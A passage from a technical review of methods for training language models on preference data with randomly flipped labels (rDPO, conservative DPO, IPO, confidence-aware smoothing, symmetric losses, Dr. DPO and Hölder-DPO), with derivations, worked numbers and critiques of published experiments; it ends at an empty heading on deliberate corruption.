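The first term is DPO's weight, and the second is the same for every comparison. Every label therefore pulls harder than under DPO, including the flipped ones, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. It may seem odd that this helps. But when ordinary DPO trains on noisy labels, the average pull towards the true preference is

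(1 − ε)σ(−d) − εσ(d) = σ(−d) − ε,

which is too low by exactly ε. The extra term acts in the right direction on a share 1 − ε of labels and in the wrong direction on a share ε, so its average effect is (1 − 2ε) × ε/(1 − 2ε) = ε. This makes up the shortfall.

For a clear pair with a true margin of 4 and a flip rate of 20%, DPO gives a correct label a weight of 0.018 and a flipped one a weight of 0.982. The average pull is −0.18, so training shrinks the margin. rDPO gives them weights of 0.351 and 1.315, which makes the average pull 0.018, the same as with clean labels.

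Random flips cancel only on average, and most pairs have a single label. Depending on whether that label is flipped, the rDPO loss on a pair varies with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) × |d| / (1 − 2ε). At a margin d of 2, this is 1.3 when the flip rate is 20% and 4.9 when it is 40%, compared with a clean loss of 0.13. Chowdhury and colleagues say the variance stays bounded, but they calculate it for the loss without the division by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out that division doesn't change the minimum, but it shrinks the signal along with the noise, so a high flip rate is just as much of a problem.

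### The guarantee and the cost in data

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in the learned parameters is at most of the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(dimension/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and the dimension is the number of parameters. The argument has two parts. At the true parameters, the gradient averages to zero in spite of the flips, and with n comparisons it strays from zero by about √(dimension/n). The loss without its division by 1 − 2ε is flatter than the clean loss by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and on a flatter loss the same stray gradient moves the minimum further.

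The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The flip rate is known, and flips are random.
- True preferences follow Bradley–Terry.
- The policy is log-linear, which means that training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, as if it changed only the last layer of a language model.
- The parameters are bounded.
- The outputs sampled from the reference model vary along every feature. Without this coverage, the data would contain no information about some of the parameters.

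With good coverage, the gap in average reward between the learned policy and the best one shrinks at the same rate. The paper also states a bound for neural networks, but it contains a term that does not shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows. Even the log-linear bound has a large constant, which grows roughly exponentially with the largest margin the policy can produce. Raising that margin from 4 to 6 makes the bound about seven times weaker.

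The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making up for a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons.

| Flip rate | Extra weight on every label | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2.00 | 25 times |

At a flip rate of 40%, 10,000 comparisons are worth about 400 clean ones.

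These multipliers compare two upper bounds, so they are not exact for every dataset, but no method could do much better. For a near-tie, the Fisher information, which measures how much a label reveals about the margin, is multiplied by exactly (1 − 2ε)². Flips remove more information from clear pairs. At a margin of 4 and a flip rate of 10%, it takes about nine noisy labels to match one clean label. Collecting cleaner labels can therefore be cheaper than correcting for bad ones, especially at high flip rates.

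### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task with known answers, in which GPT-2 Large continued the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier assigned each review a reward from 0 to 1, with higher values for more positive reviews. The researchers generated four continuations per prompt, kept pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, and trained on 10,000 of them after flipping each label with 40% probability.

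After 1,000 training steps on noisy labels, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO, and 0.83 for cDPO, which smooths the labels. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When a reward model was trained on noisy labels, correcting its loss raised the mean reward after reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94.

This test favored rDPO because the flips were random, as the method assumes, and the task can be solved simply by making every review glowing. The reward can't exceed 1, so overshooting isn't penalized, and the test would not reveal whether rDPO pushes margins too far.

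The second test used Anthropic's dialogue data, which contain natural noise at an unknown rate. The researchers tried flip rates from 10% to 40% and found that 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. They then measured how much each method raised the model's win rate against the answers people had preferred, compared with the model before preference training.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
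|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

rDPO came first with both models, but the evidence is weak. The researchers chose the flip rate by rDPO's accuracy on part of the test set and gave cDPO the same rate without tuning it separately. They reported no variation between training runs, so the two-point lead over DPO with GPT-2 could be chance. Both models are also far weaker than those that developers train today.

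### A loss with no lower limit

As the margin grows, L(d) approaches zero but the bonus keeps growing, so the rDPO loss falls without limit. Ordinary DPO's loss on any single label also keeps falling toward its minimum as the margin goes to infinity, but its weight shrinks toward zero. At a margin of 10, DPO's weight is 0.00005, while rDPO's is still at least 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%.

Only opposing labels can stop the margin from growing. In a model with few parameters, similar pairs share the same weights, so the fitted margin is a compromise between correct and flipped labels. A large network can raise the margin of each training pair separately, including the flipped ones, so the flips no longer cancel. Language models can easily do this by lowering the probability of the output labeled worse, because the logarithm of that probability has no lower limit.

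The theory avoids the problem by bounding the parameters, while in practice developers can stop training early. The IMDb experiment ran for 1,000 steps of 16 comparisons, only 1.6 passes through the data, so the network had little opportunity to memorise individual labels.

Another solution is to correct a different loss. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their method also works for IPO, a variant of DPO that penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target of 1/2. The corrected loss has a minimum, at a margin of 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). With a flip rate of 20%, the target rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the margin averaged over correct and flipped labels is 0.8 × 0.83 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.5, as it should be. The IMDb test included IPO only in its uncorrected form. Some other losses are symmetric, meaning that L(d) + L(−d) is constant. For these, the correction only rescales the loss, so developers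 can omit it.

The correction is harder to extend to rankings. The corrected loss that Chowdhury and colleagues propose sums over every possible ranking, and there are 362,880 ways to rank nine outputs. They also assume that a mistaken ranking is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones, which is doubtful because a labeler who errs is more likely to misplace one output than to shuffle all nine.

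### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Suppose that a share q of recorded labels would favor output A, and the developer assumes a flip rate of a. The rDPO loss is then lowest when the model predicts a preference of

(q − a)/(1 − 2a).

If no labels are flipped but the developer assumes a 10% flip rate, the correction turns an 80% preference into 87.5%, and no finite margin can fit a preference of 90% or more. Assuming too low a rate is safer because it only leaves part of the shrinkage uncorrected.

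With unlimited data, the flip likelihood and rDPO would reach the same solution, but they give different weights to a label that disagrees with the model's preference. At a margin of −4 and a flip rate of 10%, the label's weight is 0.98 under DPO, 1.11 under rDPO and only 0.12 under the flip likelihood. If that label was flipped, rDPO needs other labels to cancel its effect, which is already small under the flip likelihood.

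Luo and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and a linear model with 10 or 50 features. They measured the distance between the estimated and true parameters, relative to the size of the true ones. For the two methods that assume a flip rate, they chose the rate from a short list using a validation set with clean labels.

| True flip rate | DPO | Flip likelihood | rDPO |
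|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.311 | 0.445 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.212 | 0.219 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.303 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.404 | 0.436 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.634 | 0.667 |

With no flips, rDPO's error was almost three times DPO's. rDPO with a rate of zero is DPO, so the list of rates evidently did not include zero, and the extra error came from correcting for noise that wasn't there. With flips, both corrections greatly reduced the error, and the flip likelihood was slightly better than rDPO at every rate.

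The improvement was almost entirely in the size of the margins, which random flips had shrunk in DPO. Averaged over the four noisy settings, the parameters estimated by DPO and rDPO were both about 22 degrees from the true direction, so the correction did little for the ranking of outputs. The size of the margins still matters in DPO because it determines how far the language model moves from the reference model. In the same researchers' language model runs, however, rDPO recovered only part of what DPO lost to flips, even though they gave it the true flip rate.

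This distinction helps reconcile the simulations with an earlier, more optimistic result. When Natarajan and colleagues trained models with flip rates that were off by up to 40 percentage points, accuracy usually stayed close to what the correct rates gave. But accuracy depends only on which class the model favors, not on how strongly.

Both teams that developed the correction recommend choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. The held-out labels can be noisy. If a model ranks a share s of pairs correctly, it agrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)s of randomly flipped labels, so the most accurate model still scores highest. However, the assumed rate mainly affects the size of the margins, which accuracy measures poorly. The held-out rDPO loss is also unsuitable, because assuming a higher rate adds a larger bonus,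 which lowers the loss whenever the average margin is positive. It is better to score each model by the flip likelihood on held-out labels, with the same assumed rate, because this penalises margins that are too large or too small.

A developer who can carefully relabel some of the comparisons can also measure the flip rate directly. With 1,000 relabeled comparisons, an estimated flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But the two labels will also differ on some close calls, and the developer has to leave those disagreements out of the count.

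## Smoothing the labels

rDPO subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. Label smoothing adds part of it instead, which makes the model's predictions more cautious. The technique comes from ordinary classification, where networks that train on targets of 0% and 100% tend to become overconfident. With 10% smoothing and two classes, the target is 90% for the recorded class and 10% for the other.

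Eric Mitchell, who helped to develop DPO, applied smoothing to it in a 2023 note and called the result conservative DPO, or cDPO. With L(d) = −log σ(d) for the ordinary loss, the cDPO loss is

(1 − ε)L(d) + εL(−d).

Because L(−d) = L(d) + d, the cDPO loss simplifies to L(d) + εd. So cDPO is ordinary DPO with a penalty of ε per unit of margin, whereas rDPO adds a bonus of ε/(1 − 2ε) per unit. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for reward models in *GRAM* and interpret the extra term as regularization that discourages extreme scores.

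The two methods are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives cDPO's formula under the name rDPO. In TRL, a library for training language models, one setting, label_smoothing, supplies the rate for both methods, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. A developer who changes only the loss type can therefore switch from a method that shrinks margins to one that enlarges them.

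### An upper bound on the flip-likelihood loss

Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an approximation to the flip likelihood, whose loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)].

The flip-likelihood loss takes the logarithm of an average, while cDPO averages the logarithms. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The minus sign in both losses reverses the inequality, so the cDPO loss is never below the flip-likelihood loss. They are equal only at a margin of 0.

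Minimising an upper bound works well when the bound is tight, but the cDPO loss is a loose bound for the labels that matter most, those the model strongly contradicts. With ε = 0.1 and a margin of −10, the flip-likelihood loss is 2.3 and the cDPO loss is 9.0. As the margin becomes more negative, the flip-likelihood loss levels off, while the cDPO loss keeps rising almost as steeply as ordinary DPO's. In the other direction, as the margin grows, the flip-likelihood loss for a single label keeps falling, but the cDPO loss reaches a minimum and then rises.

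### A finite target for the margin

The weight with which a label pulls on its margin under cDPO is

σ(−d) − ε.

The gradient of the smoothed loss reaches zero at a margin of d = log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.4 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that point, training reduces the margin. A margin of 2.2 still allows a large change in the language model, because the margin includes the factor β. With β = 0.1, training can change the relative probability of the two outputs by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Spread over two answers of 200 tokens each, that is about 6% per token.

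IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss, also has a finite target. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) introduced it to address a weakness in DPO. If one output always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite score difference, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model then has no effect, however large β is. Preferences often look this certain when there are few labels per comparison. A single label always makes the preference look certain, and if evaluators prefer an output 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three labels will all favor it.

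IPO instead minimises (d − 1/2)², so its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5, the same margin as for cDPO with a smoothing rate of 38%. Suppose a reference model gives two outputs equal probability, and every label marks the same one as better. With β = 1, a policy trained to convergence chooses that output 100% of the time under DPO, 90% under cDPO with 10% smoothing, and 62% under IPO. Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three outputs with one label per pair. DPO learned to always choose the winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

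If a share q of the labels on a pair favor output A, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of q − 1/2, and random flips multiply this margin by exactly 1 − 2ε. The flips therefore act like a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a developer who knows the flip rate can undo the effect by multiplying β by 1 − 2ε. But IPO's squared loss is sensitive to outliers. A label at a margin of −4 produces a gradient nine times as large as one at 0, compared with about twice as large under DPO or cDPO.

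Flipped labels also limit the margins in standard DPO. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit of log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β for the difference in log-probability ratios, the same value at which cDPO stops increasing it. In the paper's experiments, the difference reached 1,041 with clean labels, but only 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. Scaled to match the result at 10%, the formula predicts 130 at 5% and 61 at 20%, which fits the results fairly well.

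The two limits are the same because the cDPO loss on a label equals the average DPO loss when that label flips with probability ε. Smoothing therefore simulates random flips, and if the labels already contain flips, it adds more.

### Shrinking the same preference twice

Suppose that evaluators prefer output A to output B 90% of the time, and that slips reverse 10% of the labels. The share of recorded labels that favor A is then

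0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Ordinary DPO fits this 82%. cDPO with ε = 0.1 smooths it again and fits

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756.

rDPO moves in the other direction and recovers (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9, as does the flip likelihood. So even when the developer knows the exact flip rate, cDPO moves the prediction further from the truth. The result is the same as if ordinary DPO had trained on labels with an 18% flip rate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* credits cDPO with reducing the damage from wrong labels, but smoothing does not remove their bias. It reduces overconfidence, which is a different benefit.

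With enough data, the model still prefers A, but smoothing reduces how far the language model moves towards it. The true margin is 2.20, DPO's is 1.52 and cDPO's is 1.13. Lowering β lets the language model move further, but no single value corrects every pair, because smoothing and flips together multiply the margin by 0.64 on near-ties and by 0.51 on this pair. A β that corrects the near-ties would still move the language model about 20% too little here.

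### Which labels lose their pull

The table shows how hard one label pulls on its margin under each method, with a rate of 10%.

| Method | Model contradicts the label (d = −4) | Model is undecided (d = 0) | Model accepts the label (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| cDPO | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.082 |
| rDPO | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.143 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.016 |

A label that the model strongly contradicts may well be flipped, but cDPO reduces its weight only from 0.98 to 0.88, far less than the flip likelihood does.

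cDPO makes more difference to labels that the model already accepts, most of which are correct. At a margin of 4, DPO still pushes the margin up slightly, with a weight of 0.018. cDPO pulls it down with a weight of 0.082, more than four times as hard. If 4 is the true margin and 10% of labels are flipped, 88.6% of the recorded labels favor the better output. The average pull is then −0.10 under DPO and −0.17 under cDPO, so smoothing makes the unwanted downward pull almost twice as strong.

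When the model does not yet prefer either response, cDPO and the flip likelihood both give a comparison a weight of 0.40, so the two methods begin training identically and differ only once the model starts to prefer one response.

### Why smooth at all

Smoothing makes training steadier. For a pair with a given margin, the gradient depends on which response was labeled as preferred, and smoothing brings the two possible gradients closer together. At a rate of 10%, the variance of the gradient is 36% lower under cDPO than under DPO, and 56% higher under rDPO than under DPO. When data are scarce, a biased estimate with lower variance can be more accurate than an unbiased one.

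Smoothing also keeps margins finite when a large network can fit every label separately. *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude, and that the probability of the preferred outputs can go to zero. cDPO only partly prevents this. A network that memorises a flipped label will still learn the wrong preference, though with 90% confidence instead of nearly 100%. And because the loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' implicit rewards, the probabilities of both outputs can still fall.

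Smoothing is useful even without an estimate of the flip rate, because a developer can treat ε as a general setting for caution and choose whatever value works best. If the labels are clean and ε is 10%, cDPO turns an 80% preference into 74%, while rDPO raises it above 80%. Being too cautious is usually less harmful than exaggerating the preference, since it keeps the language model closer to its reference model.

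### More smoothing for less certain labels

A constant rate treats obvious comparisons and close calls alike. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, asked how much smoothing each pair should get. Suppose that evaluators prefer A with probability q. The ideal gradient would use q as the target, but the data contain only a single label, so the smoothed target is 1 − α if the label favors A and α if it favors B. The expected squared error of the gradient is then proportional to

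q(1 − α − q)² + (1 − q)(α − q)²,

which is smallest at α = 2q(1 − q). A pair with a 99% preference should get 2% smoothing, a 90% preference 18%, and an even split 50%, which makes the label irrelevant.

The best α depends on how one measures error. To get the gradient exactly right as often as possible, the best α is the smaller of q and 1 − q. For a 90% preference for A, that is 10%, which makes the target exactly right at 0.9 when the label favors A and badly wrong at 0.1 the other 10% of the time.

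Both results are seriously limited because they concern a single label. Averaging over many labels reduces the variance but not the bias. If ten independent labels on similar pairs contribute to the same gradient, the best smoothing rate for a 90% preference falls from 18% to 2.7% under squared error. With a hundred labels, it is 0.3%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches.

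Nobody knows q for each pair, so their algorithm, confidence-aware label smoothing, groups pairs by how confident the model is:

1. Divide the model's predictions into bins by the probability it gives to its favorite output, such as 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
2. In each bin, count how often the recorded label has contradicted the model so far.
3. Use that share as the smoothing rate for new labels in the bin, blended with an initial guess so that early rates don't jump around.

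For example, suppose 250 of the 1,000 labels in a bin contradicted the model. If the initial guess is 10% and counts as much as 500 labels, the smoothing rate is (50 + 250)/1,500 = 20%. The algorithm adds almost no computation, because training already computes the predictions. Huang and colleagues recommend giving the initial guess more weight in the low-confidence bins, which contain most pairs early in training.

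They also worked out what the model predicts once this process settles with unlimited data. If evaluators prefer the better output with probability p, the model predicts p² + (1 − p)², the probability that two independent evaluators agree. The table compares this with constant smoothing, first on clean labels and then with 10% random flips.

| True preference | Constant 10%, clean | Confidence-aware, clean | Constant 10%, with flips | Confidence-aware, with flips |
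|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 56% | 51% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| 99% | 89% | 98% | 81% | 81% |

On clean labels, confidence-aware smoothing leaves clear preferences almost unchanged and moves the labels of close calls toward 50/50. Random flips remove this advantage because they make clear pairs look less certain, so the algorithm smooths them more. The method is meant for uncertain preferences, and its theory does not model flipped labels.

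### Does smoothing help in practice?

Huang and colleagues first tested their two formulas in logistic regression with 20 to 500 dimensions and 50 or 1,000 training examples. Using the smaller of q and 1 − q gave the lowest average test loss, and 2q(1 − q) gave less variable results. However, they set the smoothing rates from the true probabilities, which a developer would not have, and which could serve as the training targets if they were known.

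They then trained Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B on the public datasets UltraFeedback and Orca. Two judges, GPT-4 and a reward model called ArmoRM, preferred the outputs of both models more often after confidence-aware smoothing than after DPO with a constant rate. With Zephyr-7B, this held for all three initial rates they tried. These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers injected no flips and the ArmoRM score they used estimates UltraFeedback's own overall rating, so it partly measured how well the models had learned the training labels.

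Label smoothing made the reward steadier but usually lower in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, in which they flipped 40% of the labels. Over five checkpoints, the mean reward of cDPO stayed between 0.82 and 0.84, while that of DPO varied between 0.72 and 0.93 but was higher at four of the five. If the smoothing rate was also 40%, theory predicts that cDPO would move little from its reference model. A 99% preference would become 60% after the flips and 52% after smoothing, which is close to no preference.

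Smoothing worked better with a separate reward model than in DPO. After reinforcement learning, the mean reward with smoothing was 0.87, roughly halfway between the results for the ordinary loss and the unbiased correction. A likely reason for the difference is that smoothing mostly changes the scale of the scores. In DPO that directly limits how far the language model moves, while reinforcement learning can still follow the ranking of the outputs.

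Wang and colleagues also found smoothing valuable for reward models, although they note that it has often failed to help language models. Their reward model takes two outputs and predicts whether "A" or "B" is better. They trained it on 400,000 comparisons with a smoothing rate of 10%, and describe smoothing as critical to its performance. This may be partly because the reward is the model's estimated probability that an output beats a reference output. If an overconfident model gives nearly every good output a probability close to 1, the reward can't distinguish good outputs from excellent ones.

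The evidence for cDPO itself is mostly negative. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) expected cDPO to be more stable than DPO because it stops at a fixed distance from the reference model. They trained Zephyr-7B on about 5,200 conversations labeled by either humans or GPT-4 Turbo, flipped some of the labels, and averaged four runs. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10 for training on the human labels. The model scored 6.75 before preference training.

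| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.76 | 6.56 |
| 25% | 6.73 | 6.28 |
| 50% | 6.70 | 6.34 |

cDPO was worse in every case, and also with the GPT-4 Turbo labels. But this was a poor test of robustness, because flips barely affected DPO. Even with half the labels flipped, which removes all information about preferences, its score was almost the same as with clean labels. The experiment would not have revealed much benefit from handling flips well. On the larger UltraFeedback dataset, where flips did lower DPO's scores, cDPO was again worse at every flip rate.

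Those comparisons used the same β for both methods, which mixes the effect of smoothing with that of staying closer to the reference model. When Devanathan and colleagues tuned β separately for each method on the human labels with 5% flips, both improved and the gap almost vanished, with DPO scoring 7.08 and cDPO 7.06.

Tuning mattered even more for IPO. At the default β of 0.1, its score on clean human labels fell from 6.67 a quarter of the way through training to 5.48 at the end, which looks like the overfitting that IPO was meant to prevent. After tuning, it finished at 7.11, close to DPO's 7.18. Tuning may have mattered so much partly because Hugging Face's library averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an output for IPO but adds them up for DPO. With a β of 0.1, IPO's target is then a large difference of 5 per token, or a factor of about 150.

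## Limiting the pull of any single comparison

The flip likelihood and rDPO both need an estimate of the flip rate, and a wrong estimate distorts the result. An older approach from robust statistics seems to need neither the flip rate nor a list of comparisons suspected of being mislabeled. It uses a loss that limits how far any single data point can move the fitted model, however wrong that point is.

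### Influence functions and redescending losses

An influence function measures how fast a fitted model moves as bad data enter the training set. Suppose that a small share ε of the comparisons are bad, and that θ stands for the parameters with the lowest average loss. As ε rises from zero, θ moves at the rate

dθ/dε = H⁻¹ w(d) ∇d, averaged over the bad comparisons.

Here H is the curvature of the loss on clean data, w(d) is the weight that a label with margin d gets in the loss gradient, and ∇d is the gradient of that margin with respect to the parameters. The bad labels don't affect H, and ∇d is usually limited in size, so the choice of loss controls the damage mainly through w(d).

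In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) study how the influence of a flipped label changes as the pair becomes clearer and the margin approaches minus infinity. Under IPO's squared loss, the influence grows without limit. Under DPO, it levels off because the weight never exceeds 1. A loss is redescending if the influence returns to zero, so that the most extreme contradictions have no effect.

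### Symmetric losses

Symmetric losses, for which ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) equals a constant K at every margin, offer a different protection, which concerns random flips and not extreme ones. If labels flip at random at a rate ε, a comparison with a margin of d under its true label has an average loss of

(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d) = (1 − ε)ℓ(d) + ε[K − ℓ(d)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + εK.

The term εK is the same for every model, and 1 − 2ε is positive when the flip rate is below one half, so the noisy loss ranks all models in the same order as the clean loss. In 2017, Ghosh and colleagues proved a version of this result for any number of classes. It holds for any kind of model, and the developer doesn't need to know ε. But the proof applies to averages over unlimited data. Flips multiply the differences in loss between models by 1 − 2ε, so with limited data they require about as many extra comparisons as they do under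 rDPO.

DPO's logistic loss is not symmetric, because ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) rises from 1.39 at a margin of 0 to 4.04 at a margin of 4. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(d) = σ(−d), is symmetric because the two terms always add up to 1. It also redescends, since its weight, σ(d)σ(−d), peaks at 0.25 at a margin of 0 and falls toward 0 as the margin grows in either direction. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − d, is symmetric but doesn't redescend, because its weight is the same at every margin.

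The sigmoid loss can slow learning. If training moves a pair's margin at a speed equal to the label's weight, raising the margin from 0 to 4 takes 9% longer than under DPO, but raising it from −4 to 0 takes almost 13 times as long. DPO usually starts with every margin at zero, so the delay mainly affects pairs that the model first learns to rank wrongly from other data.

A second drawback is that the loss ignores the strength of preferences. If 60% of the labels on a pair favor output A, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin in favor of A grows, just as it does at 99%, though more slowly. Some form of this problem is unavoidable. When 82% of recorded labels favor A, the true preference may be 90% with a 10% flip rate, or 82% with no flips. A loss whose result never changes when random flips are added has to give both cases the same margin, and by the same argument it has to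 treat every preference above 50% alike. Without the flip rate, we can tell from the labels on a pair which output is better but not by how much.

### When the order of outputs is enough

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that for some purposes a reward only needs to put outputs in the right order. Their method, SymPO, puts DPO's margin into a symmetric loss. They prove that if a reward ranks all outputs correctly, the policy that best trades off that reward against drift from the reference model earns a higher true reward than the reference model does. It does so by shifting probability from worse outputs to better ones.

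The proof assumes that most evaluators prefer the output with the higher true reward, that every pair of outputs can appear in the data, and that the reference model gives every output nonzero probability. The second assumption is unrealistic for language, where almost none of the possible answers ever appear in the data. The conclusion is also modest, because even a tiny improvement on the reference model satisfies it.

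Nishimori and colleagues also allow one flip rate for pairs where the first output is better and another for pairs where the second is. Swapping the outputs reverses the label, so they can average the two rates. In their example, the first output is better in 80% of pairs, and labels flip only when the second is better, and then half the time, so the overall rate is 10%. This averaging works only if an output's position is unrelated to its content. To motivate the two rates, they describe an annotator who always favors GPT-4's answers over those of an older model. But that annotator is wrong every time the older model's answer is better, and their theorem requires both rates to be below one half, so it doesn't cover this case, and a symmetric loss would learn the annotator's bias.

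### Dr. DPO and its second temperature

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, limit the pull of suspect pairs by comparing each pair with the rest of the data. Their loss, Dr. DPO, is

−β′ log mean[σ(d)^(1/β′)],

where β′ is a second temperature, separate from DPO's β. Differentiating shows that it multiplies each comparison's DPO weight by

σ(d)^(1/β′) / mean[σ(d)^(1/β′)].

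If the model assigns a low probability to a pair's label, the pair has a high loss and gets a small multiplier. In Wu and colleagues' example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. Their multipliers are about 2 and 0 when β′ = 0.1, and 1.42 and 0.58 at the recommended default of β′ = 1. As β′ grows, both multipliers approach 1 and the method approaches ordinary DPO.

Dr. DPO minimises the loss on the most favorable reweighting of the training data, which gives high-loss pairs less weight on the assumption that they are mislabeled. Wu and colleagues describe this as preparing for the worst case, but it is the reverse of distributionally robust optimization, the theory they draw on. That theory considers every distribution close to the training data and minimises the loss on the worst of them, which gives high-loss examples more weight. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct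 Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it this way to prepare for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data.

This limits the method's guarantee, which holds for the favorable reweighting that Dr. DPO selects but not for every distribution near the training data. As stated, the theorem covers any distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, and bounds its loss by the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes with more data. The training data are at distance zero from themselves, so the bound should apply to their average loss. But if half of a large dataset has a loss of 0.1 and half has a loss of 1.0, the average loss is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is only 0.45.

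The effect of β′ is clearer for a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately. Suppose a share q of the recorded labels favors A.

- Above β′ = 1, Dr. DPO settles at DPO's margin, log[q/(1 − q)], multiplied by β′/(β′ − 1). With β′ = 2, it doubles every margin.
- At β′ = 1, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss, so the guarantee against random flips applies.
- Below β′ = 1, the result depends on where training starts. With β′ = 0.5 and q = 70%, a model that initially gives A less than a 30% chance moves even further towards B.

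Random flips at rate ε multiply the margins of near-ties by 1 − 2ε. Setting β′ to 1/(2ε) exactly undoes this, so tuning β′ is much like estimating the flip rate. The formula gives a β′ of 5 for a flip rate of 10% and 2.5 for 20%, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the best β′ falls as they flip more labels.

The equivalence with the sigmoid loss holds only if the mean in the formula is taken over the whole dataset. Computing the mean over small batches gives an approximation, and with one comparison per batch the multiplier is always 1, so the method reduces to plain DPO.

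### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues start from the fact that minimising DPO's loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a measure that is very sensitive to outliers. They replace it with a more robust divergence from the Hölder family. The loss for one comparison becomes

γσ(d)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)σ(d)^γ,

and its weight is γ(1 + γ)σ(d)^γ σ(−d)². The setting γ determines how quickly the weight fades when the model contradicts a label. At the default, γ = 2, a label has a weight of 0.375 at a margin of 0 and 0.002 at −4.

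This loss is provably redescending if the gradients of the language model's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly. But an influence function measures the effect of an infinitesimal amount of contamination, so the theorem doesn't cover a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped. The influence also vanishes only at extreme margins. At a margin of −1, a flipped label still has 62% of the pull it would have at 0.

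For heavier contamination, Fujisawa and colleagues add the tail assumption that a model matching the clean data would give almost no probability to any flipped label. Random flips violate this assumption because they affect close pairs as often as clear ones. However, at Hölder-DPO's default of γ = 2, the loss is 2σ(d)³ − 3σ(d)², and its values at d and −d always add up to −1. The loss is therefore symmetric, which protects it against random flips without the tail assumption. Fujisawa and colleagues do not mention this.

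The paper claims that no earlier method redescends, based on proofs for DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. These proofs don't cover the flip likelihood, whose pull also fades. The proof for Dr. DPO appears to be mistaken. It divides a flipped pair's multiplier by the average over flipped pairs only, so the multiplier doesn't shrink when all of them become extreme. Dr. DPO divides by the average over the whole dataset, so the pull does fade to zero in that case.

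The method also estimates what share of the labels is clean:

mean[σ(d)] × sum[σ(d)^γ] / sum[σ(d)^(1+γ)].

If the trained model gives a probability of 1 to 800 correct labels and 0 to 200 flipped ones, the first factor is 0.8 and the ratio is 1, so the estimated contamination is the correct 20%. But close calls also raise the estimate. If the model gives 95% to half of the labels and 50% to the rest, the estimate is 15% even when no label is wrong. A network that has memorised every label gives them all a probability near 1, so the estimate is near zero.

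With film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20% but less accurate at higher rates. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which γ to trust. The estimates were nearly perfect on a curated dialogue dataset whose preferred answers came from GPT-4. Most pairs in that dataset are presumably clear, as the tail assumption requires.

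Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's original dialogue data, with no flips added, were contaminated. They inspected comparisons that the method would remove and found many harmful requests where both answers gave information the model should have withheld. These look more like choices between two bad answers than reversed labels.

### Deliberate corruption

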